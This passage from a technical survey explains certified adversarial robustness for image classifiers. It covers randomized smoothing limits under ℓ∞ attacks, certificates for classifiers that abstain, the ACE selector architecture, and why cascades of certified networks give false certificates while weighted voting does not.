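| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.0180 | 4.6 |
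| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388.0 | 0.0026 | 0.66 |

An attacker who has to save the result as an ordinary image file can change pixel values only by whole steps, so on ImageNet the certificate covers no ℓ∞ attack. Researchers usually test ℓ∞ attacks of 8 or 16 steps. Certifying 8 steps takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. With 100,000 samples, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ even if every vote agrees, so 8 steps on ImageNet would require a σ of at least 3.2, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1.

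### Three impossibility results

The conversion uses noise designed for ℓ2, and in 2020 three groups proved limits on how much better any other noise could do for ℓ∞. Their results cover the whole family of ℓp sizes, (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), which includes ℓ1 and ℓ2 and has ℓ∞ as its limit as p grows.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is independent in each coordinate, with the same symmetric distribution everywhere. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up all the noisy values and compares the total with a threshold. Independent noise partly cancels in a sum, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the total by εd. Moving the total by one standard deviation therefore takes an ε of only σ/√d, whatever the shape of the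 noise. If the certificate uses only the shares of the top two classes, the largest ℓp radius it can guarantee is

(σ/(2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p))) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

For ℓ2, the exponent of d is zero, so the limit does not depend on image size. For ℓ∞, the exponent is ½, so the limit shrinks as 1/√d, as the converted Gaussian radius does. Uniform noise, the best choice for ℓ1, is much worse for ℓ∞. Its radius is below 2λ/d for any vote, which is about 1/300 of a step on ImageNet with λ = 1.

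*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) covers any noise distribution, including one with dependent coordinates. It requires the guarantee to hold for every base classifier whose top class leads by a given margin. The noise must therefore have nearly the same distribution after any allowed shift, because otherwise some base classifier could detect the shift and change its vote. In d dimensions, the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lie at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from its centre, so the noise has to be wide enough to hide shifts of that length in many directions at once.

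Yang and colleagues go further and let the noise distribution vary from input to input. They assume a two-class problem in which the certificate uses only the winning class's vote share. They also require smoothing to preserve enough information that, for any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier has different vote shares at the two.

| Result | Noise allowed | Information used | Effect of d when p > 2 |
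|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Independent and identical in every coordinate | Shares of the top two classes | At fixed σ, the radius shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) |
| Blum and colleagues | Any, but the same for every input | The winner's lead | At a fixed radius, the variance per pixel grows as d^(1 − 2/p) |
| Yang and colleagues | Any, and may vary with the input | The winner's share | The radius shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) |

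These theorems describe growth, and their constants differ greatly. To certify an ImageNet classifier against an 8-step attack from a vote of 75% to 25%, Gaussian noise would need σ = 18. Kumar and colleagues' bound implies that any noise with independent coordinates would need a standard deviation of at least 8.6, which is still far too much for a classifier to work well. Blum and colleagues' bound gives a minimum of only about 0.6, a level at which classifiers still work well. Their theorem therefore leaves open whether noise with dependent coordinates could do much better for images of this size, though nobody has found any that does.

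### Do larger pictures make up for it?

Cohen and colleagues observed that an image with twice the width and height tolerates twice the noise, which allows twice the ℓ2 radius R. The larger image also has four times as many values, d, so √d doubles too and the ℓ∞ radius R/√d stays the same.

This is compatible with the impossibility results. Blum and colleagues prove that the standard deviation must grow as √d, and in this example it does. Their conclusion that the noise will eventually overwhelm the picture assumes that the picture's useful content does not grow with the noise. Yang and colleagues call their condition on information very mild, but for ℓ∞ it covers even two pictures that differ in a single pixel, black in one and white in the other. A classifier does not need to distinguish such pictures. Pictures of different classes usually differ in many pixels, and in more of them at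 higher resolution.

The reply removes the penalty for higher resolution, but it doesn't make the ℓ∞ radius larger than it was for the small picture. Even at CIFAR-10's size, an 8-step certificate from a 75% vote needs σ = 2.6. The benefit is also hard to see in practice. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the correct class gets almost the same share of the votes on different data sets, so the ℓ2 radius stays about constant and the ℓ∞ radius shrinks as pictures get larger. This is weak evidence against the reply, because the data sets with larger pictures also tend to have more classes.

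### Voting under a second kind of noise

All three theorems apply to certificates that use only limited information about the base classifier, so using more information might avoid their limits. The runner-up's share p_B is the easiest to add, but a bound on it has to cover every class that might be the runner-up. On ImageNet this normally means dividing the failure probability α among 1,000 classes. Delattre and colleagues use a first round of samples to group the rare classes together, which leaves three to five groups and gives tighter bounds with no extra computation. This improves the estimate of p_B, but Kumar and colleagues' limit holds even when p_B is known exactly.

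Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing (Li et al.) also counts the base classifier's votes under a second noise distribution. The worst-case base classifier must then match both vote shares, which rules out many of the classifiers that limit the ordinary radius. For example, a half-space that gives the winner 60% of the votes misclassifies some short draws of the noise. If the second distribution contains only short draws and the real base classifier gets them all right, it cannot be that half-space.

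In principle one extra distribution is enough. Li and colleagues prove for two classes that if the second noise covers exactly the region that the base classifier assigns to one class, the certificate gives the smoothed classifier's true robust radius. Nobody knows that region for a neural network, so they make a weaker assumption. The base classifier must be correct on essentially all Gaussian noise up to some length, and a fixed share of the draws, such as half, must be that short. They also replace the main Gaussian noise with a variant whose length varies much more. For sufficiently large d, the certified ℓ2 radius is then at least

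0.02σ√d.

Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which no longer shrinks as images get larger. At σ = 0.5, this is about 2.5 pixel levels on the 0–255 scale.

Sampling takes most of this away. A finite number of unanimous votes cannot prove that the classifier is right on all short draws, and even a tiny possible share of errors suppresses the growth with √d. In their ImageNet experiments, Li and colleagues split the usual 100,000 samples equally between the two distributions. The table compares certified accuracy with the ordinary certificate for the same networks and the same main noise:

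| Training | Certificate | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-type augmentation | One distribution | 47.0% | 33.2% | 13.7% | 3.6% |
| Gaussian-type augmentation | Two distributions | 48.4% | 35.3% | 18.7% | 5.7% |
| Consistency | One distribution | 49.8% | 36.8% | 19.1% | 8.5% |
| Consistency | Two distributions | 52.4% | 39.3% | 22.6% | 10.4% |

With the first kind of training, the radius at which 18.7% of pictures still qualify rises from about 1.7 to 2.0. This gain is real but far smaller than one that grows with √d. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training and the standard certificate did as well or slightly better. They suspect that training methods designed for their certificate would help.

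### Using the smoothness of the base classifier

The worst-case classifier in the standard proof switches abruptly from one class to another at a flat boundary. Delattre and colleagues assume instead that the base classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1 and have a known Lipschitz constant L. A score then cannot fall from 1 to 0 over a distance shorter than 1/L. With this gradual slope in place of the abrupt switch, the smoothed score changes more slowly, so the certified radius grows.

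The gain is largest when the vote is close and the noise is narrow compared with 1/L. In Delattre and colleagues' example, with L = 4 and σ = 0.12, their formula gives a radius about 18% larger than the standard one for a nearly even vote. The advantage disappears as the vote approaches unanimity, and also at larger σ, because the noise then already blurs the boundary more than the slope does.

The value L = 4 is only an estimate. It comes from searching near an input for the place where the score changes fastest, and such a search can miss the steepest place. The safe alternative is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of all the layers. For LiResNet, a network built to have a small Lipschitz constant, the search gave 4.8 and the product was 6. With L = 6, the gain for a nearly even vote falls to about 8%. For an ordinary 110-layer network trained with the same noise, the search gave 19 and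 the product was about 10 billion, which is too large to increase the radius.

Delattre and colleagues therefore present their larger radii as an explanation of why smoothed classifiers resist attacks better than their certificates suggest, not as exact guarantees. Even a proven constant would not remove the dependence on √d. A score that slopes gently along the direction in which all pixels change together can have the same L whatever the picture's size, and an ℓ∞ attack can still push every pixel in that direction.

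### Counting only some of the votes

Some systems discard some of the noisy copies, such as those on which the base classifier is unsure, and count votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines what such a vote can certify. If a system keeps one copy in ten and 90% of those vote for A, only 9% of all the noisy copies are kept and classified as A. The radius theorem applies to that 9%. Using 90% in the formula can give a false certificate, because an attack can also change how many copies the system keeps.

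Their simplest example has one input value and σ = 1. The system discards noisy copies between −1 and 1. Copies below −1 vote for class 0, and copies above 1 vote for class 1. At the input −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the prediction changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Of all copies, including discarded ones, 18.4% vote for class 0 and 13.6% vote for class 1. With these shares as p_A and p_B, the full formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

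This correction is always sound, but the radius it gives can be much smaller than necessary. Khilji and colleagues show that knowing the shape of the set of kept copies allows a larger radius. If the set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the usual formula is valid for the votes that count. For other sets, the Rényi divergence bound from 2018 gives a valid radius from the same votes, provided there is a proven limit on how widely the kept copies spread in any direction, wherever the attacker moves the input.

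They tested this on 2,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for the CIFAR-10 classes, with a filter for which they could prove such a limit. At σ = 0.25, the three methods certified these numbers of correctly classified pictures:

| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.2 | ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, shares of all copies | 725 | 0 |
| Filtered, with the limit on spread | 892 | 381 |
| No filter | 948 | 529 |

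Knowing the shape recovers much of the radius that filtering loses, but counting every vote still certifies more pictures. It also did so for a released CIFAR-10 network that keeps only copies with a confidence above 0.9. At radius 0.5, the usual formula gave a certified accuracy of 60.1% for the filtered votes, but the sound figure was 32.0%. Without the filter, certified accuracy was 39.2%. Khilji and colleagues also searched for failures on 128 pictures and confirmed 12 cases in which the prediction changed inside the radius given by the usual formula.

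## What does a classifier gain by abstaining?

In Khilji and colleagues' tests, discarding the base classifier's uncertain votes certified fewer images than counting every vote. In other cases, discarding votes enlarges the certified radius, and the vote shares alone determine by how much.

A classifier can abstain at two points. The base classifier f can abstain on a noisy copy, for example when no class has a high score, while the smoothed classifier still returns the class with the most votes. Alternatively, f votes on every copy, and the smoothed classifier abstains unless the top-class probability p_A exceeds a confidence threshold τ. Both rules are deliberate, whereas CERTIFY abstains when its samples do not establish a majority.

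### Withheld votes

Suppose that f votes for class A on 60% of the noisy copies, votes for the strongest rival B on 5%, and withholds its vote on the other 35%. The short formula, R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), gives a radius of 0.25σ. In that formula a withheld vote counts the same as a vote for B, so withholding gains nothing. The full formula, with p_B bounded separately, gives

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − Φ⁻¹(0.05)) = (σ/2)(0.253 + 1.645) = 0.95σ.

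An attacker may be able to turn withheld votes into votes for B. The formula already accounts for this because it limits how fast B's share can grow, wherever the new votes come from.

Only the real classes can compete in the smoothed vote. If abstention counted as a class, it would be the runner-up with 35%, and the radius would shrink to 0.32σ. Khilji and colleagues showed that each class's share must also be a fraction of all the noisy copies, including those on which the classifier abstains.

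Whether withholding votes helps depends on how they would have split between A and B. If f had to vote on every copy and the extra 35% split evenly, the radius would be 0.76σ, so withholding them is better. If four fifths of them went to A, the radius would be 1.17σ, and withholding them would be a mistake. The break-even point is about 65% for A, so withholding votes can help even when they would be right more often than wrong.

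Bounding p_B from samples takes little extra work. Sheikholeslami, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers*, use the fact that no rival can have more than the share left over by A and the withheld votes:

p_B ≤ 1 − (p_A + p_W),

where p_W is the share that f withholds. This covers every rival at once, so nobody has to identify the runner-up. With 100,000 samples, and the failure probability α = 0.001 divided equally between the bounds on p_A and p_B, the radius in the example falls only from 0.95σ to 0.93σ.

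### Where withholding has helped

The gain is clearest in a variant of random ablation. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, consider an attacker who can change everything inside a small square. Their base classifier classifies one vertical band of the picture at a time, with the rest hidden. An MNIST digit is 28 pixels wide, so there are 28 bands (a band that runs off one edge continues at the other), and all the votes can be counted without sampling. If the bands are two pixels wide, a 5 × 5 patch touches at most six of them. In each of those six, the attacker could remove one vote from the winner and add one to a rival, so, leaving ties aside, the prediction is safe if the winner leads by more than 12 votes.

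Many bands of a handwritten digit are black. If class A gets 16 votes, class B gets 2, and the classifier abstains on the 10 blank bands, A leads by 14 and the prediction is safe. If the blank bands all voted for B, A would lead by only 4. Levine and Feizi let the classifier vote for a class only when its score exceeds a threshold. At this band width, certified accuracy on MNIST rose from 19.2% to 53.2%, and natural accuracy from 72.8% to 96.8%. The threshold also lets a band vote for several classes, so abstaining may not explain all of the gain. On CIFAR-10 the best certified accuracy rose only from 57.4% to 58.1%, possibly because a band of a photograph always contains some information.

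Sheikholeslami and colleagues applied the idea to denoised smoothing, where the pretrained classifier is often unsure about the denoised pictures, which lowers natural accuracy. They add a rejector, a small network that decides whether each vote should count, but the smoothed classifier itself never abstains. On CIFAR-10, they report considerably higher natural accuracy without a loss of robustness, especially at medium and high noise levels. According to the survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), accuracy improved with both denoisers tested.

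It makes sense that the benefit is largest under strong noise, because the winner then often has less than half of the votes. The short formula does not apply in that case, but a separate bound on p_B can still certify the winner.

### A filter with too large a radius

In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a similar filter, which they call conditional smoothing, mainly for graph classifiers. Each graph is a network of nodes and edges, and the noise adds or deletes edges at random. On Citeseer, a network of scientific publications linked by citations, the filter alone raised certified accuracy against 20 deleted edges from 51.7% to 61.3%. For CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.7, they report a rise from 26.2% to 53.5%.

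The CIFAR-10 figure is probably much too high. The theorem behind it uses shares of the *kept* votes in the radius formula. In the example where A gets 60% of the votes, B gets 5% and 35% are withheld, A has 92.3% of the kept votes and B has 7.7%, so the theorem gives a radius of 1.43σ. That is too large for a base classifier with flat boundaries that returns A on one side, B on the other, and withholds its vote in a strip between them. Shifting the input by just over 0.95σ towards B gives B more votes than A, whether or not the total includes the withheld votes.

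How much this matters depends on how many votes the filter removes. Correcting the same error nearly halved certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for the filtered CIFAR-10 network that Khilji and colleagues examined. An attack on a graph can also change which noisy copies pass the filter, so the Citeseer figures need a similar check.

### Refusing below a threshold

Now let f vote on every copy, and let the smoothed classifier return a class only if its share of the votes is above τ, where τ is at least ½. An attack on a correctly classified input can make the smoothed classifier abstain or return a wrong class. A guarantee that the answer stays the same rules out both, while a guarantee that the answer never becomes a different class still allows abstention.

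Both radii follow from the Lipschitz property that Salman and colleagues proved in 2019. Moving the input by a distance r lowers Φ⁻¹ of A's share by at most r/σ. The answer therefore stays A as long as

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(τ), or r < σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

With two classes, the classifier returns B only if B's share is above τ, which means that A's share is below 1 − τ. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − τ) = −Φ⁻¹(τ), this cannot happen as long as

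Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > −Φ⁻¹(τ), or r < σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) + Φ⁻¹(τ)).

The table gives both radii for p_A = 0.95:

| Threshold τ | Answer stays the same | Answer never becomes the other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.64σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.7 | 1.12σ | 2.17σ |
| 0.8 | 0.80σ | 2.49σ |
| 0.9 | 0.36σ | 2.93σ |

At τ = 0.5 the classifier abstains only on a tie, and both radii equal the ordinary one. Raising τ above 0.5 adds σΦ⁻¹(τ) to the second radius and subtracts the same amount from the first. The higher threshold turns possible wrong answers into refusals, but it doesn't make the votes more stable. Both radii are exact for two classes if we know only p_A, because the half-space classifier attains them.

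The second guarantee also covers inputs on which the classifier abstains before any attack. With p_A = 0.7 and τ = 0.8, the classifier returns no class, but an attacker would still have to move the input by at least 1.37σ to make it return B. With more than two classes, the first radius is unchanged, and the distance to a wrong answer becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the largest share of any wrong class. For p_B = 0.01 and τ = 0.8, this distance is 3.17σ.

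Sampling affects the two guarantees differently. A deployed system can return a class only when the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on that class's share is above τ. Within the second radius, B's true share is no more than τ, so the system returns B with probability at most α, even with few samples. But near the edge of the first radius, A's true share may be only just above τ, and the system will usually abstain unless it draws very many samples.

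### Letting "uncertain" win the vote

Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, combine the two kinds of abstention. Their base classifier returns "uncertain" when a measure such as the entropy of its class probabilities is too high. "Uncertain" is then a candidate in the smoothed vote, and the smoothed classifier refuses to answer if it wins. With p_U for its share, they give one radius for a prediction that stays the same,

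(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(max(p_B, p_U))),

and another for a prediction that never becomes a different class,

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A + p_U) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With 60% for A, 5% for B and 35% uncertain, these are 0.32σ and 1.64σ.

The first radius follows from Cohen and colleagues' theorem, with "uncertain" as one more class. The second does not hold for this voting rule. The proof merges A and "uncertain" into one group and shows that B cannot get more votes than the group. But B can still win if the group's votes are split between A and "uncertain". In the example, after an attack of 1.22σ, some base classifiers give B just over a third of the votes and A and "uncertain" slightly less than a third each. The formula is correct for a stricter rule, under which the smoothed classifier returns a class only if that class gets more than half of all the votes. Few pictures have a winner with less than half, so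 the stricter rule would probably change the published figures only slightly.

Däubener and colleagues tested networks that other groups had already trained. They chose each uncertainty threshold so that accuracy on a separate set of images fell by at most one percentage point. The table compares certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, with entropy as the measure of uncertainty. The calibrated network combines a diffusion denoiser with a classifier trained to become less confident in the direction of adversarial examples.

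| Network | Radius | Stays the same | No "uncertain" option | Never another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with noise | 0 | 73.7% | 74.8% | 73.7% |
| Trained with noise | 0.4 | 47.9% | 48.1% | 48.9% |
| Trained with noise | 0.8 | 21.6% | 21.7% | 21.9% |
| Calibrated | 0 | 75.2% | 75.9% | 75.2% |
| Calibrated | 0.4 | 44.1% | 47.8% | 48.8% |
| Calibrated | 0.8 | 14.0% | 23.7% | 24.4% |

The gains in the last column are at most about one percentage point. For the calibrated network at radius 0.8, the loss in the third column is nearly ten points, so an attacker could force many more refusals than the proof previously allowed.

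The abstract of Däubener and colleagues gives a more favourable figure, an increase of up to 20.93% in the second radius. This is the average relative change per picture for a calibrated network at σ = 0.3, with uncertainty measured by the lead of the top score. The first radius fell by 11.75% in the same test. Averaging relative changes also gives a lot of weight to pictures whose original radius was tiny, where a large percentage change may be a very small distance.

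The "uncertain" option sometimes enlarges even the first radius, when it takes more votes from the runner-up than from the winner. If it changes a vote of 60% to 40% into 55% for A, 20% for B and 25% uncertain, the radius grows from 0.25σ to 0.40σ. Däubener and colleagues found that the radius grew for between 0.6% and 8.2% of correctly classified pictures, depending on the network and data set. It shrank for many more pictures, and for most networks the largest group saw no change because f almost never returned "uncertain" for them.

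Letting "uncertain" win the vote is also useful outside of attacks, when a picture belongs to none of the classifier's classes. Däubener and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 classifier 200 such pictures, of telephones and keyboards, and it answered "uncertain" more often than it did on CIFAR-10 pictures. A system that only withholds votes would still have to name one of the ten classes.

### Is there always a trade-off?

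*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that, for two classes with fixed decision boundaries, enlarging the region of inputs that a classifier refuses always raises its nominal error and lowers its adversarial error. The nominal error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier gets wrong or refuses. The adversarial error is the share of perturbed inputs that it gets wrong without refusing.

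Enlarging the region where a classifier abstains can't reduce its nominal error. Unperturbed inputs in the added region that it used to classify correctly now count as errors, and those it misclassified were errors already. The adversarial error can't increase, because perturbed inputs in the added region that the classifier used to misclassify no longer count as adversarial errors, and nothing else changes. Each error changes strictly if the inputs that affect it fall in the added region with positive probability.

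For example, suppose two equally common classes have inputs that are single numbers, with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1. The boundary is at 0, and the attacker shifts every input by 0.5 towards the wrong side. Without refusals, the nominal error is 15.9% and the adversarial error is 30.9%. If the classifier refuses everything between −0.5 and 0.5, the adversarial error falls to 15.9% and the nominal error rises to 30.9%, but only 6.7 points of that nominal error are wrong answers and the other 24.2 are refusals.

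The theorem is correct, but it depends heavily on whether each of the two errors includes refusals. If refusals also counted as errors under attack, enlarging the region could never reduce the adversarial error. If they counted as errors in neither case, enlarging it would reduce both errors. Al Makdah and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a refusal is better than a wrong answer and worse than a right one, and they note that other definitions are possible.

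The theorem also depends on the class boundaries staying fixed. It applies to a smoothed classifier with a confidence threshold, because raising τ enlarges the region where the classifier abstains without moving the boundaries. It does not apply to withheld votes, which can change which class wins, so it is consistent with the higher natural accuracy that Sheikholeslami and colleagues report without a loss of robustness. Retraining the base classifier also moves the boundaries, so it can improve both errors as well.

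### How to count abstentions

Suppose a classifier with a threshold gets 70 of 100 test pictures right, gets 5 wrong and abstains on 25. Its accuracy is 93% on the pictures it answers, but only 70% on the whole test set. Without the threshold, it might have got 82 right and 18 wrong. Comparing only 93% with 82% would hide the fact that the threshold removed 12 correct answers along with 13 wrong ones.

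Papers should therefore count refusals as not correct when calculating natural accuracy, and should also report the shares of wrong answers and refusals. If a system passes refused inputs to another network or retries them at a different noise level, these figures must describe its final answers.

Each of the two guarantees needs its own certified accuracy under attack. A classifier that always abstains never returns a wrong class, so it would get a perfect score if only the second guarantee were measured. Däubener and colleagues prevent this by counting a picture towards either accuracy only if the classifier answers correctly before the attack.

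*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes a compromise in which the penalty for a refusal stays the same or falls as the perturbation grows. A refusal can then be penalised almost as heavily as an error when the picture is nearly unchanged, but only lightly when it is heavily altered. The two radii fit this scheme well. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.95 and τ = 0.8, a correct answer stays the same up to a distance of 0.40 and cannot become wrong before 1.24. The penalty under an attack smaller than 1.24 can therefore never exceed the penalty for a refusal at 0.40.

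## How can a certified network be joined to a more accurate one?

A classifier that abstains on doubtful inputs can pass them to a second network. The first network then needs to answer only where it can give a certificate, and the second can be as large and accurate as desired because it doesn't need a certificate. Mueller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021) built such a system, ACE, in *Certify or Predict*. It uses deterministic certification, so it needs no noisy samples.

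### A selector and two networks

ACE combines a small certification network with a core network, which can be any accurate image classifier. A selector decides which of them answers for a given picture. If c(x) and k(x) are the class scores from the certification network and the core network, the output is

h(x) = s(x)·c(x) + (1 − s(x))·k(x),

where the selector's output s(x) is either 1 or 0. The formula looks like an average, but it is a switch. At any input, one network supplies the whole answer and the other has no influence.

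The selector can be a separate network with a yes-or-no output, usually with the same architecture as the certification network. A natural choice is to train it to predict whether the certification network can classify the picture correctly and certify the result.

The alternative needs no third network. It uses the entropy of the certification network's class probabilities,

H(x) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

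which is zero if one class has all the probability and 2.30 if ten classes share it equally. The certification network answers when H(x) is below a threshold, and the core network answers otherwise. With ten classes and a threshold of 0.4, the top class needs a probability of at least 86%, and 93.2% is always enough, however the rest is spread.

The research group eth-sri published its program *ACE* with training instructions. The first step is to train the core network with adversarial training and, separately, the certification network with a method that keeps its bounds tight. The simplest such method is interval bound propagation, which computes a lowest and a highest value for every unit in the network and trains on the worst output these values allow. Training starts with small perturbations and little weight on the worst case, and gradually increases both.

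The selection network then starts as a copy of the certification network, and either all of it or only its last layer can be retrained. An entropy selector instead requires retraining the certification network with an extra loss term for the entropy, usually with a weight of 0.5. Neither method changes the core network, so a better one can replace it later without retraining the other parts.

### What a certificate requires

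A certificate for the certification network alone is not enough. An attacker might change the selector's decision and so hand the picture to the core network, which may give a different answer. For a ball of allowed perturbations around x, there are three ways to rule out a change of class:

- The selector provably chooses the certification network everywhere in the ball, and that network provably returns the same class everywhere in the ball.
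- The selector provably chooses the core network everywhere in the ball, and the core network provably returns the same class everywhere in the ball.
- The selector might choose either network, but both provably keep their class throughout the ball, and it is the same class.

In the last case, an attacker who fully controls the selector still gains nothing. But the second and last cases both require a certificate for the core network. Core networks are usually too large for deterministic certification and have not been trained to have tight bounds, so eth-sri recommends against trying to certify them. In practice, all of ACE's certificates come from the first case.

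ACE cannot have a higher certified accuracy than its certification network alone, because every picture that ACE certifies is one that the certification network certifies too. ACE gains natural accuracy but loses the certificates on pictures that the selector sends to the more accurate network, or might send there under attack.

Proving that the selector's choice is constant is an ordinary certification problem. A selection network is a two-class classifier, so bound propagation applies to it directly. For the entropy selector, a single bound can prove that both the selector's choice and the predicted class are constant. If the top class keeps a probability of at least 93.2% throughout the ball, the entropy stays below 0.4 and the class cannot change.

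The certification network can also work on a smaller version of the picture than the core network, which makes its bounds easier to compute. For ℓ∞ attacks, the certificates remain sound if the picture is shrunk by averaging blocks of pixels, because changing each pixel value by at most ε changes each average by at most ε.

### What ACE achieved

Mueller and colleagues reached 90.1% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 27.5% certified accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255 (two pixel steps). They report that earlier certified defences lost far more natural accuracy to reach a similar certified accuracy.

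A hypothetical example shows how such a result can arise. Suppose the selector sends 40% of the pictures to the certification network and the rest to the core network, and each network gets 90% of its pictures right. Natural accuracy is then 90%. If the system can prove 75% of the certification network's correct answers, certified accuracy is 27%.

As a rough comparison, a certified network from 2018 had a natural accuracy of 67.7% and a certified accuracy of 52.7% at the same perturbation size. ACE certifies about half as many pictures but classifies 22 percentage points more of them correctly. Any selector would produce part of this trade-off. If 52% of the pictures were assigned at random to the 2018 network and the rest to an uncertified network with 95% accuracy, certified accuracy would match ACE's 27.5% and natural accuracy would be about 81%. ACE's natural accuracy is about nine points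 higher than that, which suggests that its selector assigns pictures to the network that suits them, although some of the difference may come from better certified training.

The program also supports Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, but deterministic certification scales poorly, which limited ACE on harder data sets. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) replaces the deterministic parts with smoothed networks and describes its ImageNet results as the first with both high certified and high natural accuracy.

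### Why a cascade is unsound

A cascade uses certificates instead of a selector to choose which network's answer to return. It runs several certified networks in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer. If no answer is certified, it returns the last network's answer without a certificate. Eric Wong and colleagues built such cascades in 2018 and reported higher certified accuracies than any of the single networks had.

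Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that these certificates can be false even if every network's own certificates are true. Their counterexample needs only two networks and two nearby inputs. In a concrete version, the input is a single number and the allowed perturbation is 1. Both networks return "cat" for lower numbers and "dog" for higher ones, but the first switches at −0.5 and the second at 1.5. Each certifies its answer if the input is more than 1 away from its switching point.

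| | Input 0 | Input 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First network | dog, no certificate | dog, certified |
| Second network | cat, certified | cat, no certificate |
| Cascade | cat, apparently certified | dog, apparently certified |

Both networks' certificates are correct. The second network returns "cat" everywhere between −1 and 1, as its certificate at 0 guarantees. But from about 0.5 upwards the first network has its own certificate, so the cascade stops without running the second. The cascade's answer therefore changes at about 0.5, although it has apparently certified "cat" to a distance of 1.

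ACE's condition rules out this error. A cascade of two networks also has a selector, which chooses the first network wherever that network has a certificate. In the example, this choice changes between −1 and 1 and the first network has no certificate at 0, so none of the three cases applies and ACE would not certify the input. A cascade that tries several noise levels in turn has the same fault, which a later section discusses.

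Mangal and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples against the cascades that Wong and colleagues published. The table gives some of their results. The fourth column shows the share of the supposedly certified, correctly classified pictures for which they found an adversarial example within the certified distance.

| Data set and perturbation | Best single network, certified | Cascade, claimed | False certificates found | Cascade's accuracy under attack |
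|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56.2% | 65.4% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58 | 44.0% | 74.5% | 52.0% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 10.5% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 16.0% | 20.8% | 17.7% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 50.3% | 58.7% | 2.7% | 57.2% |

In the first row, the cascade appeared to add less than one percentage point to the best network's certified accuracy, but it made the classifier far easier to attack. The 88% figure highlighted in the abstract comes from MNIST, however. On CIFAR-10, the share of false certificates was between 3% and 18%.

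Mangal and colleagues found that a cascade's accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of its best member in seven of the fifteen cascades they tested, all seven on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was higher every time, though a stronger attack might change that. These results don't support their statement that it is almost always lower. The claimed certified accuracy was too high for all fifteen cascades.

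### Why voting is sound

Mangal and colleagues' replacement is a weighted vote. Each network votes for a class with a fixed weight, and the weights add up to 1. The class with the most weight wins, whether or not its votes have certificates. The ensemble certifies the result only if

certified weight for the winner > all uncertified weight + certified weight for any one rival.

The proof considers the worst case within the ball. A network with a certificate cannot change its vote there, so the winning class keeps at least its certified weight. A rival class keeps its own certified weight and gains at most all the uncertified weight. If the inequality holds, that total is too small to overtake the winner. In the example with "cat" and "dog", each network has half the weight, so at input 0 the certified weight for "cat" does not exceed the uncertified weight, and the vote gives no certificate.

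Voting can raise certified accuracy in principle. Suppose three equally weighted networks each classify and certify 50 of 100 pictures correctly, and exactly two networks succeed on each of 75 pictures. The vote then certifies those 75. Three such networks cannot do better, because they have 150 successes in total and each certified picture requires two.

Real networks did not complement one another so well. Wong and colleagues had trained each later network on the pictures that the earlier ones could not certify, so the sets of pictures that the networks certified hardly overlapped. An equal vote among the larger CIFAR-10 networks certified 18.1% at 2/255, against 52.7% for the best network alone. When Mangal and colleagues chose the weights to maximise certified accuracy on training data, one network typically received more than 99% of the weight. They also trained three networks separately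 on the full data set, but these were too similar for voting to help. Voting did not certify more pictures than the best single network in any of the tests.

Voting also doesn't work for joining a certification network to a core network that has no certificates. The combination can have certificates only if the certification network has more than half of the weight. But then it decides every vote, and the core network can never correct the other's mistakes. The core network can have influence only if the vote takes account of how confident the networks are.

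### Blending the probabilities

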